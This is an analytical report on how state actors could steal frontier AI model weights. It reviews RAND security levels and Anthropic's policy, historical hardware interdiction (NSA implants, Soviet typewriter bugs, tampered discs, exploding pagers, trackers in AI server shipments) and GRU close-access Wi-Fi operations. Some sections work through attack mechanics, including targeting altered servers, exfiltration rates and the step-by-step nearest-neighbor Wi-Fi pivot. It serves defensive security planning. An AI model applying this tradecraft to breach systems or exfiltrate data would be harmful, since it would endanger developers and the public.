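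The SL4 recommendation is also weaker than some of the text around it. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that even teams backed by top-tier states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe if they had the stolen weights. RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard state operations, not top-priority ones, so a developer at SL4 would struggle to make that argument if a leading state made stealing its model a top priority. Anthropic allows some flexibility by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, so members of such a regime would not have to plan against one another.

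Anthropic (2026) reported in its announcement of the rewrite that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The frameworks share the general approach of tying safeguards to capabilities, but companies that take this approach can still disagree about which states and insiders to plan for.

### What a company cannot do alone

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it no longer promises to reach the higher levels of protection by itself because they might prove impossible without collective action. It quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Because that judgement is only about SL5, it does not show that SL4, the level Anthropic recommends but does not promise, is out of reach for one company.

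Anthropic has a better argument about competition. RAND expects SL4 to require sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. A developer that makes those sacrifices alone may fall behind its rivals, and a state that cannot steal its model may be able to steal a similar one from a less careful company. The public would then gain little from the first company's sacrifice. This is a good reason to want a common standard, though a company with a clear lead over its rivals cannot rely much on this argument.

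Some protections depend on the state more directly. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies protecting algorithmic insights may need government help from level 4 upwards. At level 5 they call for staff with security clearances or equivalent checks, and for isolated buildings that can take years to build and accredit. Governments also know about the unpublished attacks that RAND's interviewees described. Developers' security chiefs would learn more if officials told them in confidence which methods those attacks used than they would from another round of expert scores.

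The laws that Anthropic mentions (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act) require developers of advanced models to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Publication can help outsiders see which attackers a company has decided not to plan for, but it does not give the company cleared staff or intelligence about who is trying to recruit its engineers. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had moved slowly, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level.

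Relying on government also carries a risk. RAND mostly assumed that the thief would be a foreign state working in secret, but it warned that companies would find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. If a company in such a country asked those services to vet its staff and inspect its servers, it would be giving a possible thief a way in.

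A company that expects government help still has work to do before that help arrives. Even if officials vet its engineers, the company decides how many of them need access to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that might one day need level 4 or 5 to start planning now for secure buildings, staff vetting and supply chain checks, because none of these can be set up quickly in an emergency.

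## Hardware interdiction: how it works and how well it is documented

Supply chain checks take a long time to set up, so a developer has to judge early whether interdiction is an established practice. Public evidence shows that the United States altered equipment on its way to customers, and that the Soviet Union almost certainly did too. The evidence doesn't show how often either country did so, and none of the known cases involved model weights. Official documents describe some of the cases, while others depend on forensic work or anonymous sources.

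### The NSA's account of June 2010

The best source on how interdiction works is an NSA newsletter item from June 2010, which became public through the press on 13 May 2014. The head of the agency's Access and Target Development department wrote it for colleagues. By this account, partners in other intelligence agencies helped the NSA divert the shipments to a secret location. There, employees of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit that Joyce later led, opened the packages and used a "load station" to install the beacon, which contacts the agency once the device is running. They repackaged the equipment and sent it on.

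The beacon that contacted the NSA after several months was in equipment for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment's internet backbone. NSA staff used it to gain further control of the device and found that the backbone also carried a mobile phone network they had never broken into. The agency was soon automatically collecting billing records, which showed who called whom and from where. From there it reached the records of other mobile networks in the region and a switch that gave it the content of calls.

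The author called this "a very successful operation" and ranked interdictions among "the most productive operations in TAO", because they place access points inside hard-to-enter networks in advance. In the Syrian case, the altered device gave the hackers a way in, and most of the intelligence came from remote hacking after the beacon called back.

This is excellent evidence that the practice existed, since it is a top-secret description of the agency's own work, with photographs. It is weaker evidence of how well interdiction works, because the author belonged to the branch that carried out these operations and chose one success to describe. The author doesn't say how many shipments the agency altered, what the work cost, or how often it failed. "Productive" could mean that half of the altered devices called back, or that only one in fifty did but yielded enough intelligence to justify altering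 them all.

Other leaked documents suggest that interdiction was routine enough to have its own staff and terminology. The Intercept (2014) described TAREX, a programme that the NSA directs and funds and runs jointly with the US Army's intelligence command. A guide to the programme lists "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling" among its operations, and another NSA document defines supply-chain operations as interdiction that modifies equipment on its way to a target. A leaked NSA catalogue includes a server implant that someone without technical training could install during an interdiction. The catalogue lists the implant as already released, at a unit cost of $0, which presumably covers an extra copy of the software but not the staff needed to divert the shipment.

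These documents are good evidence of an established practice, because an agency is unlikely to produce a programme guide and a catalogue for something it has done once or twice. However, they contain no count of operations either.

### Cisco's reply

The newsletter item appeared alongside a new book about the NSA, and press coverage linked it to Cisco, a large American maker of network equipment. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, first issued three days later, said the published material identified no specific Cisco products, no interdiction or implant techniques, and no new security flaws. Cisco also denied working with any government to weaken its products.

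All of this is compatible with the NSA's account. An agency that can open a finished router in transit doesn't need the manufacturer's help. Without technical details, Cisco could not tell customers what to look for, so it advised them to tighten their network settings and compare the traffic leaving each part of the network with what they expected. That might catch a beacon when it contacts its operators, but the Syrian beacon took months to do so, and a brief message would be easy to miss among the traffic of a national backbone.

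Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, reported that the published photographs showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box, and that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, had complained personally to President Obama. By March 2015, Cisco was offering to ship equipment to decoy addresses so that an interceptor could not tell who had ordered it. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that the NSA might have access to Cisco's customer records or might tamper with equipment at the factory. One reader noticed that nothing in the document identified the Syrian device as Cisco's.

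Cisco's actions show that a large manufacturer found the allegation credible enough, or damaging enough to sales, to change how it delivered its products. They add little to the evidence that interdiction happened, because the company may have known only what newspapers had reported.

### Soviet bugs in American typewriters

The Soviet Union had used a similar method against the United States decades earlier. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, describes how American engineers found Soviet implants inside IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow.

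In 1983 the NSA learned through a foreign tip that a friendly government had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in equipment at its embassy. NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that if the KGB was making this much effort against a Western ally, it would surely target the Americans too. In February 1984 President Reagan responded by approving a secret plan, Project GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and inspect the old machines in the United States.

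Staff moved about 10 tons of equipment into the embassy and 11 tons out, mostly by hand because the Soviets had turned off power to the lift. About 25 people then searched for bugs six days a week, and the head of the NSA's communications security organisation offered $5,000 to whoever found one. Many of them expected to find a bug in a cipher machine. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits hidden in a metal bar that ran along its length. He later said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after so many X-rays.

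The Selectric has a small ball covered in characters, which turns and tilts to bring the right one over the ribbon. Metal arms control this movement, in a different combination for each character. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with versions with a strong magnet in the tip, and sensors in the hidden bar detected how the magnets moved. The bug converted each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored eight codes, then sent them by radio in a short burst to a nearby listening post.

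Four bits allow only 16 codes, so some characters had to share one. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball does not move when a typist presses those keys. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets could probably have reconstructed the text statistically.

Investigators found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three at the US consulate in Leningrad. The first had arrived in October 1976 and the last in January 1984, and the Soviets developed five versions of the implant in that time. They could switch the bugs off remotely when inspectors visited, and they had them transmit in the same frequency band as local television stations. An American technician examined the embassy's typewriters in 1978, when the bugs ran on batteries, but he assumed that a bug would draw on the machine's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and some electrical parts.

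The FBI thought Soviet intelligence officers had most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters, before the machines reached the embassy or consulate. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. Nobody saw the installation, so the FBI's explanation is an inference, but investigators found no sign that an American had helped. If the explanation is correct, GUNMAN was a case of interdiction in the strict sense.

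The evidence that the bugs existed and worked is about as strong as evidence of espionage can be. Engineers took the altered machines apart, whereas nobody has publicly produced a chip in the Super Micro dispute. The NSA's historian had a reason to praise the agency's engineers, but the basic facts embarrassed the US government.

Much less is known about the damage, and a victim may never find out what it lost even when it has the implant. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not establish which offices the typewriters had been in or who had used them.

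GUNMAN is also a rare case in which press reports can be checked against an official account. In March 1985, CBS cited unnamed sources in reporting that Soviet agents had bugged about a dozen embassy typewriters, which was broadly correct. *Discover* magazine then published an outside expert's theory that a listening device timed the sounds of the typing, which was wrong.

### Infected discs in the post

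In 2015 the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky published research on hackers it named the Equation Group, which it considered the most advanced it had seen. According to *Equation Group*, a profile by the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, many believe that the group belongs to a state and may be part of the NSA. When discussing who was responsible, Kaspersky did not name a country, but it did list code names the hackers had left in their software.

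In one of the group's operations, described in Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), some participants in a 2009 scientific conference in Houston later received a CD of conference material in the post. While they looked at a slideshow of photographs, the disc tried to take control of their computers and install an implant. Securelist's *Equation Group*, a more detailed account on Kaspersky's research site, found that the disc used three software flaws, two of which were zero-days at the time.

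The implant sent the attackers basic information about the computer. They could then install more powerful spying tools, or remove the implant if the victim did not interest them. The implant needed an internet connection, and it was designed to uninstall itself if it could not reach the attackers for 180 days.

Kaspersky had the malicious files and published identifying details that other researchers could use to look for them. This is strong forensic evidence that the disc was infected, and the rarity of the malware makes an accident very unlikely. The evidence of interdiction is much weaker. Kaspersky used that word, but said it "is unknown" how the attackers intercepted the discs, and that it did not believe the organisers were knowingly involved. The attackers might have swapped the discs in the post or tampered with the master copy before anyone duplicated it. Kaspersky also found an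 infected installation disc for Oracle software, but did not establish how it was infected.

Securelist called the Houston disc "a rare and unusual operation" for the group, and presumed that the attackers used the method only against important people they could not reach otherwise, for example through an infected website. That fits the NSA's description of interdiction as a way into hard targets. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group worldwide but found only these two examples of tampered discs, which gives some support to the view that interdiction is exceptional.

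The same research shows that an attacker can sometimes put an implant in a device's hardware without touching it, so a customer can receive a clean machine and still end up with a compromised one. The Equation Group had a tool that could rewrite the built-in software of hard drives from about a dozen product families. An implant placed there would survive wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Kaspersky found only a few victims of this tool.

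### Pagers from a false supplier

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, exploded across Lebanon. Many of the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Hezbollah had bought the pagers from suppliers that Israel secretly controlled. Nobody is known to have diverted them in transit, although people often mention them in discussions of hardware interdiction.

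*Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024) recounts a television interview with two retired Israeli intelligence agents. They said the Mossad had used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo into a partnership. Hezbollah had begun buying booby-trapped walkie-talkies about ten years before the attack. By September 2024 its members were also carrying 5,000 booby-trapped pagers.

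The main difficulty was that the altered pager was bulky and had no history as a product. Reuters' *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah* found online shops, product pages and forum posts in archived websites that seemed intended to reassure anyone who looked up the pager. A salesperson kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's buyer accepted. When the pagers arrived, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious. It later noticed the batteries drained faster than expected, but continued to hand the pagers out.

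Israel's responsibility is not in serious doubt. DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed in November that he had approved the operation. How it worked is less certain, because the account depends on the two disguised former agents, unnamed people with knowledge of Hezbollah's investigation, and the web archives. Reuters could not establish where the pagers were made.

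Former Mossad chief Yossi Cohen has made much broader claims. He claimed in an interview that he invented the "manipulated equipment method" between 2002 and 2004, and that Israel had altered devices in "all the countries that you can imagine" (summarised in JNS's *Pager operations extend to 'every country you can imagine,' ex-Mossad chief says*). Unnamed Mossad sources told The Jerusalem Post that front companies had sold tampered equipment to Iran in 2003 and 2004. They said some altered products sent back data such as locations, some were listening devices, and some exploded.

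The two accounts agree but may not be independent, since the newspaper's sources also gave Cohen much of the credit. Cohen had recently published a book that covered his time at the Mossad, and an intelligence service may benefit if its enemies distrust everything they buy. His claim about the method's worldwide reach is therefore much weaker evidence than the official confirmation of the pager attack.

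Sealed boxes and secret delivery addresses help a buyer against interdiction but not against a false supplier, because they protect goods only after they leave the seller. AI developers buy their most important servers from a few well-known manufacturers, so a new front company should struggle to win such an order. It may have a better chance of selling them cables, spare parts or office electronics, which attract less scrutiny.

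### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

In the most recent case, also the closest to AI, Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), a version of the Reuters report, attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the AI server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro containing chips from Nvidia and AMD.

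The trackers were usually in the packaging. But two of the sources said that one 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person reported seeing pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

The sources in the server trade didn't know who had installed the trackers or at what point in the journey. Officials may have opened the boxes in transit, which would be interdiction, or someone at a manufacturer or shipping company may have helped them, which would be closer to supplier cooperation. Reuters could not determine how often the authorities used trackers on chip shipments or when they had started. US agencies had long tracked restricted goods such as aircraft parts this way, though Fortune (2025) noted that the technique's use on semiconductors was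 relatively new.

The companies' responses do little to confirm or refute the report. Dell said it was not aware of such a government programme, Super Micro declined to comment on any tracking, and AMD did not reply. Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products, but the report was about the government's actions.

This press report relies on anonymous sources. Seven people from two different parts of the story is a respectable number, and one of them claimed to have seen pictures, but no official document or examined device is publicly available. No US agency appears to have confirmed the report since. CBS's report on the typewriters is a reason to take such sources seriously when they say that an operation took place, but they are less useful for working out exactly how it was done.

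If the report is correct, a state can hide a device in a shipment of AI servers, and sometimes inside a server. A location tracker does much less than a spying implant, though. It has its own power and radio, transmits its location, and doesn't need to interact with the computer. Nothing in the report suggests that US authorities tried to read data from the servers, let alone steal model weights.

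A later case provides more evidence that outsiders can handle AI servers on their way to a customer. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others over an alleged scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the indictment alleges that a logistics firm in Southeast Asia moved servers from their original packaging into unmarked boxes before sending them on. These allegations concern smugglers, whose customers would have expected an irregular delivery, whereas an intelligence service would have to make the package look untouched.

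US lawmakers, meanwhile, have been considering a bill to track chips openly. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Interviewed for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSET, favoured estimating a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers. The chip industry's US trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

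*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Legal location checks would be public, so they would not be evidence of covert tampering, but they might reduce the need for hidden trackers.

### What an implant would still have to do to get weights out

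To steal weights through an altered server, a state would have to alter one that will later handle those weights. Feldgoise notes that an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each step gives an interceptor another opportunity, but a longer chain also makes it harder to know where a particular machine will end up. Even a correct delivery address identifies only the data centre, and the customer may not yet have decided which servers will run its best model.

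As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer receives 10,000 servers, of which 100 will ever hold the weights that the attacker wants. If the attacker alters one server at random, there is a 1% chance that it will hold those weights. Altering 20 raises the chance of hitting at least one of the 100 to about 18%, but also gives the developer 20 chances to notice the tampering. An attacker with a source inside the company could choose servers much better. The attacker might also prefer network equipment, as the NSA did in Syria, since there are fewer devices to alter and more data passes through each.

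The implant would then need to obtain the weights in a usable form. An encrypted copy is useless without the key. The weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, but a developer may split a large model across several servers, so a single implant might capture only part of it. Stealing a password or key that opens a complete copy elsewhere might be more practical.

The attacker also has to get the data out of the building. The Syrian beacon and the implant on the Houston disc contacted their operators over a network, and the typewriter bugs needed a listening post nearby. A server that runs AI models may have no direct connection to the internet. The implant would then have to reach the internet through other machines, or the attacker would have to send someone close enough to pick up a radio signal.

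Even with a connection, the size of the weights is a serious obstacle. A fast typist produces about five characters a second, so a typewriter bug that used four bits for each character would send about 20 bits a second. That was enough to copy secret memos as embassy staff typed them, but one terabyte would take more than 12,000 years to send at that rate. A modern implant could send data far faster, but its operators would still have to choose between speed and secrecy. At a million bits a second, one terabyte takes about three months, which gives the victim a long time to notice. At a billion bits a second, it takes a little over two hours but produces a much larger spike in outgoing traffic.

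An interdiction aimed at model weights would therefore probably resemble the Syrian operation more than the typewriters. The implant would give the attackers a position inside a network they had failed to enter by other means, and hackers would then do most of the rest remotely. They would face the same internal barriers and limits on outgoing data as an intruder with a stolen password, although an altered server could defeat some of those defences if it helped enforce them.

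## Close-access operations: Wi-Fi intrusion and physical entry

Russian military intelligence (the GRU) has gained the same kind of foothold by sending hackers to the hotels and offices its targets were using, without intercepting a shipment. On 4 October 2018, US prosecutors announced charges against seven GRU officers, and the Dutch government described how it had caught four of them in The Hague that April. These disclosures are the best public evidence of when a state sends people to a target and what it risks by doing so.

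According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, filed in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, GRU teams travelled when phishing from Russia had failed to produce a good enough login. After breaking in, a team passed its access to colleagues in Russia, who searched the victim's systems and copied what they needed.

The rule fits some trips better than others. In early August 2016, hackers in Russia captured the passwords of several employees of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which had helped expose state-sponsored doping of Russian athletes. Two hackers then flew to Rio de Janeiro on 13 August, during the Olympics. But one of them had already been in Rio from 10 to 19 July, and the first attack on WADA that the indictment describes, a scan of its network, took place on 18 July. The indictment also doesn't mention failed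 remote attacks on the Canadian organisation that the GRU hacked from Lausanne, or on the organisation it targeted in The Hague.

Prosecutors may have left earlier attempts out. In *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the US Department of Justice said only that failed remote hacking was "likely" the reason for the Rio operation. An Olympics or a conference also puts many targets on a few hotel networks on dates known in advance, so the GRU may sometimes have sent a team without waiting for phishing to fail. A company therefore can't count on seeing failed phishing emails before a team arrives.

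### Hotel Wi-Fi in Rio and Lausanne

The two travelling hackers were Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov. While they were in Rio, a colleague in Russia looked up a hotel chain where Olympic and anti-doping officials were staying and, minutes later, the Wi-Fi routers in some of its hotels and ways of breaking into them. On 19 August, about 15 hours before the pair left, an International Olympic Committee official logged in from Brazil to WADA's database of drug tests and medical exemptions. The hackers captured the login and used it, along with a second login belonging to the same official, to get into the database. The large exports of data came on 29 August and 6 September, after the pair had gone home. The thieves could reach only the part of the database that the official's accounts could open.

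On 6 September the conspirators also took over the email account of a US anti-doping official who was still in Rio. It held more than 90,000 messages, or about 10 gigabytes. They then tried the official's credentials on 33 other systems belonging to the US agency and failed each time. One terabyte of model weights would be a hundred times the size of that mailbox, so a team trying to steal them would be more interested in the other systems that an employee's login might open.

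The Lausanne operation went further, from a hotel's Wi-Fi into an organisation's network in Canada. A senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (CCES) was attending a WADA conference and using the hotel's Wi-Fi. According to the indictment, Serebriakov travelled to Lausanne on 18 September and stayed at the same hotel, while Morenets stayed at another nearby. The next day they broke into the hotel's network, and through it into the official's laptop. On 20 September the official found an email in their "sent" folder that they had not written, with a fake phone signature that read "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". The same day, the conspirators began using the official's credentials to move into the CCES network. They kept their access until at least 24 October, when CCES took the network offline.

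A four-night hotel booking thus led to more than a month of access to a network on another continent. Guards and good Wi-Fi security at the Canadian headquarters would not have stopped the first step. AI researchers also take work laptops to conferences, and an intelligence service that wants their logins can target them in whichever city is most convenient.

### The hire car in The Hague

In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in Britain. On 10 April Morenets and Serebriakov flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports with two support officers, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin. A Russian embassy official met them and took them through customs.

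The support officers hired a car the next day. On 13 April the team parked it beside the OPCW's headquarters with the boot facing the building. The boot held equipment that could intercept Wi-Fi signals from a distance and collect users' logins. The team could control it from a laptop or over a mobile connection. A jacket hid the antenna. The equipment was running when Dutch military intelligence stepped in, according to the Dutch announcement reprinted in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The Dutch defence minister said the men had not breached the OPCW's systems.

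The Dutch also seized a backpack containing a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device that imitates a legitimate network so that people connect to it by mistake. It costs about $100, according to *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), an article on a blog about signals intelligence. The men carried $20,000 and €20,000 in cash. Morenets had kept the receipt for a taxi from a street behind his unit's Moscow headquarters to the airport. The team had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and Serebriakov had searched online for the Swiss laboratory that analysed samples for the OPCW.

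His equipment also held traces of earlier trips.

| Place and date | Apparent target | What puts the hackers there | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro, August 2016 | Anti-doping officials at the Olympics | A photograph of Serebriakov dated 14 August | Stolen logins and athletes' medical records |
| Lausanne, September 2016 | Officials at a WADA conference | Connections to the Wi-Fi of two hotels | Access to the CCES network for over a month |
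| Kuala Lumpur, December 2017 | The investigation into the shooting down of flight MH17, according to the Dutch government | A connection to one hotel's Wi-Fi | None given |
| The Hague, April 2018 | The OPCW | Dutch officers caught the team with its equipment running | No breach |

The Lausanne records are the strongest of these traces because they match both hotels, although they cover 20 to 22 September and the indictment dates the break-in to the 19th. The photograph shows that Serebriakov was in Rio but not what he did there. The Kuala Lumpur record shows only that somebody used the device at a hotel.

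No jury has tested this evidence, and a trial is unlikely because all seven defendants live in Russia. The Russian foreign ministry said the four men were technicians who had come to test the cyber security of Russian diplomatic missions. That doesn't explain the antenna hidden under a jacket and pointed at the OPCW, or the planned trip to the Swiss laboratory. The Hague operation is among the best-documented close-access operations, while the accounts of Rio and Lausanne depend more on prosecutors' claims.

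### What getting caught cost

The Dutch put the four men on a plane to Moscow, and none of them went to prison. According to *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught in hacking* (2018), a Reuters report in The Star, the Netherlands did not immediately prosecute them because it considered the operation a military matter, not a police one. The report says the Netherlands expelled them, but the signals intelligence blog says it never did so formally. RAND warns that physical intruders often face heavier penalties than hackers, but this seems to apply less to officers who travel on diplomatic passports.

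The GRU lost its equipment, and traces on it revealed earlier operations. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018), a 35-page presentation, made the men's identities and methods public. The government said it had taken this rare step to make it harder for the men to work abroad again. But *The Evolution of Russian Physical-Cyber Espionage*, by the security company Trellix, reports that the GRU later put Serebriakov in charge of Unit 74455, one of its best-known hacking units. A Dutch newspaper found that the GRU was sending phishing emails to the OPCW a month after the failed operation.

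The signals intelligence blog argues that the receipts and old Wi-Fi records show how little risk the GRU thought it was taking in the Netherlands, rather than incompetence. This is plausible, because officers who expected a search would presumably have brought clean devices. The operation's four travellers, car, radio equipment and support from Moscow also fit easily within the 100 people and $10 million of RAND's OC4 class. That expense would hardly deter a government that wanted a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but the diplomatic embarrassment might.

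### Joining the Wi-Fi from another country

By early 2022, hackers from the same part of the GRU had found a way to avoid sending anyone to the target. In *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) describe an intrusion that their security company, Volexity, investigated at an unnamed organisation in Washington, DC. The attackers wanted information about Ukraine shortly before Russia invaded it.

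TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) and SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* together give the sequence:

1. The attackers tried passwords against many accounts on one of the organisation's internet services and found valid ones for three employees.
2. They could not use them there because the service also required a second proof of identity. The office Wi-Fi asked only for a username and password, but the attackers were thousands of miles out of range.
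3. They broke into another organisation across the street and looked for a computer with both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter.
4. They controlled that computer over its cable connection and used its Wi-Fi adapter to join the target's network with the stolen passwords.

Volexity also found that the attackers had broken into a third organisation nearby and connected to the other two from there. They had entered one of the neighbours through a remote-access system that didn't require multi-factor authentication.

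About a month after the defenders thought they had dealt with the intrusion, the attackers returned through the guest Wi-Fi. The organisation believed this network was completely separate from its internal network, but one machine was connected to both, and one of the stolen passwords still worked.

This method removes the risk of arrest because none of the attackers is near the target. Investigators who trace the Wi-Fi connection will find a neighbour's computer rather than a hire car with officers inside. Prosecutors can still charge people in Russia, but the attackers don't have to pass through a foreign airport or risk leaving a backpack behind. They had less control, however, because they needed a neighbour with weak security and a suitable machine within range.

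Volexity took two years to attribute the attack. The attackers mostly used tools built into Windows, which left few distinctive traces. In April 2024, Microsoft published details of a hacking tool that it considered unique to this GRU group. The file names and paths matched those Volexity had seen in 2022, so Volexity attributed the attack to the group with high confidence. The evidence is good, but it comes from a single company's investigation of an unnamed client.

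MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024. Volexity published its report in that final month, so the end date is weak evidence that the attacks lasted that long. Trellix found no evidence that any Russian group had used the method again, and suggested that it requires too much planning and leaves too many records in Wi-Fi logs. Trellix also listed physical reconnaissance as a drawback, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers in Washington needed any. Other cases may have gone unreported because the neighbour never noticed the intrusion.

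Services can also protect their officers by paying someone else to take the risk. In 2025, Dutch media reported that police had arrested two 17-year-olds in The Hague on suspicion of operating a Wi-Fi sniffer, a device that records wireless traffic, near the offices of the EU police agency Europol, its judicial counterpart Eurojust and the Canadian embassy. According to Trellix, the reports suggested that Russian handlers might have recruited or paid them, and German authorities had already warned the public about "disposable agents" whom foreign services hire online. If the allegations are correct, the service risked two teenagers who probably knew little about it. This resembles RAND's idea of a service that anonymously hires local criminals, but a sniffer only gathers information that might help with a later break-in.

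Demand for such work may be growing. Burrows (2026), in *Russian spies are more aggressively trying to steal Western technology*, links Russia's increased efforts to the strain of sanctions on its wartime economy.

### American close-access teams

The United States also sends hackers into the field. NSA's *Expeditionary Access Operations*, a set of internal slides, describes a close-access programme that uses certified teams to break into computers and Wi-Fi networks. The programme belonged to TAO, the same unit that altered equipment in transit. According to NSA's *Tailored Access Operations 2007*, the unit's field division gained access to isolated networks so that colleagues could work on them remotely.

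The GRU divided the work in the same way, but it sent teams where phishing had not produced a good enough login, while the NSA's field division handled networks that remote hackers could not reach at all. A developer that disconnects the systems holding its weights from the internet blocks most remote attacks, but it also gives a determined state a stronger reason to send somebody.

Other leaked NSA files describe the agency's Wi-Fi tools. The Intercept (2016) published material about a broad infiltration tool codenamed BADDECISION. According to the signals intelligence blog, it redirects a target's wireless web traffic to an NSA server, which can then infect the computer with spyware. It apparently worked even on networks with the standard encryption of the time. A related system, BLINDDATE, ran on a mobile antenna or a drone, and one slide shows it in use in Afghanistan. The blog compares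 BLINDDATE to the equipment in the boot of the GRU's car. The files are good evidence that the NSA built these tools and took them into the field, but they don't show how often the tools worked.

The Special Collection Service, which the NSA and CIA run together, avoids travel by permanently stationing teams inside US embassies, near its targets, to listen to communications. The CIA and the military had run separate programmes, sometimes with listening posts at opposite ends of the same building, until Congress told the agencies to merge them, which they did in 1979. *The State of Covert Collection* (2006), an interview with the service's leaders in the NSA's staff newsletter, put the number of sites at 82, down from a peak of 88 in 1988. The leaders described the sites as costly to maintain. They had closed the one in Caracas, then reopened it when Hugo Chávez came to power. In the first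 part of the interview, the director told potential recruits that the job offered a chance to sneak through someone's "backyard" and set up covert collection.

NSA's *Special Collection Service* (2011), a conference presentation, lists Wi-Fi among the signals the service could use for collection and for moving data in and out of a target. It describes the service's position as a "home field advantage in adversary's space". An embassy site could therefore help an implant communicate from a building without an internet connection, if the implant can transmit by radio and the building is within range.

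The target exploitation programme, TAREX, combined close-access work with human intelligence and also supported hardware interdiction. The Intercept reported that, according to a 2012 guide, TAREX had staff in South Korea, Germany and Beijing and at US embassies elsewhere, and that they took part in CIA and FBI operations. A former US intelligence officer said its teams in Afghanistan had two or three people. The guide does not explain what the staff abroad did or how many operations they carried out.

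Like the NSA's files on interdiction, these documents are better evidence of a routine capability than any single case would be. But they describe what the United States had between 2004 and 2012, and it is an inference that Russia or China has a similar organisation.

### Breaking into buildings

Some operations require physical entry. In 2013 the intelligence historian Matthew Aid reported in *The Role of CIA Covert Ops in Penetrating Foreign Computers* that the CIA broke into buildings for the NSA when the NSA could not get into a system remotely. He put the number at more than a hundred operations over the previous decade. The targets included foreign governments and some of the world's largest multinational companies. Officers planted spyware on servers, tapped cables and stole or copied backup tapes and disks. In one case, a surveillance team from a European service was watching a militant's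 flat when two men entered, loaded software onto his laptop and left in under two minutes. An official of the service later worked out that they were from the CIA.

Aid relied on unnamed intelligence sources, and no document confirms his total. If it is roughly right, the CIA carried out about ten such break-ins a year. NSA's *Expanding Endpoint Operations*, a newsletter item from September 2004, reported that TAO carried out 20 to 25 remote operations a day and that more than 100 a day were planned. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a remote operation may be one of many visits to the same computer, but the gap is large enough to suggest that physical entry was rare by comparison.

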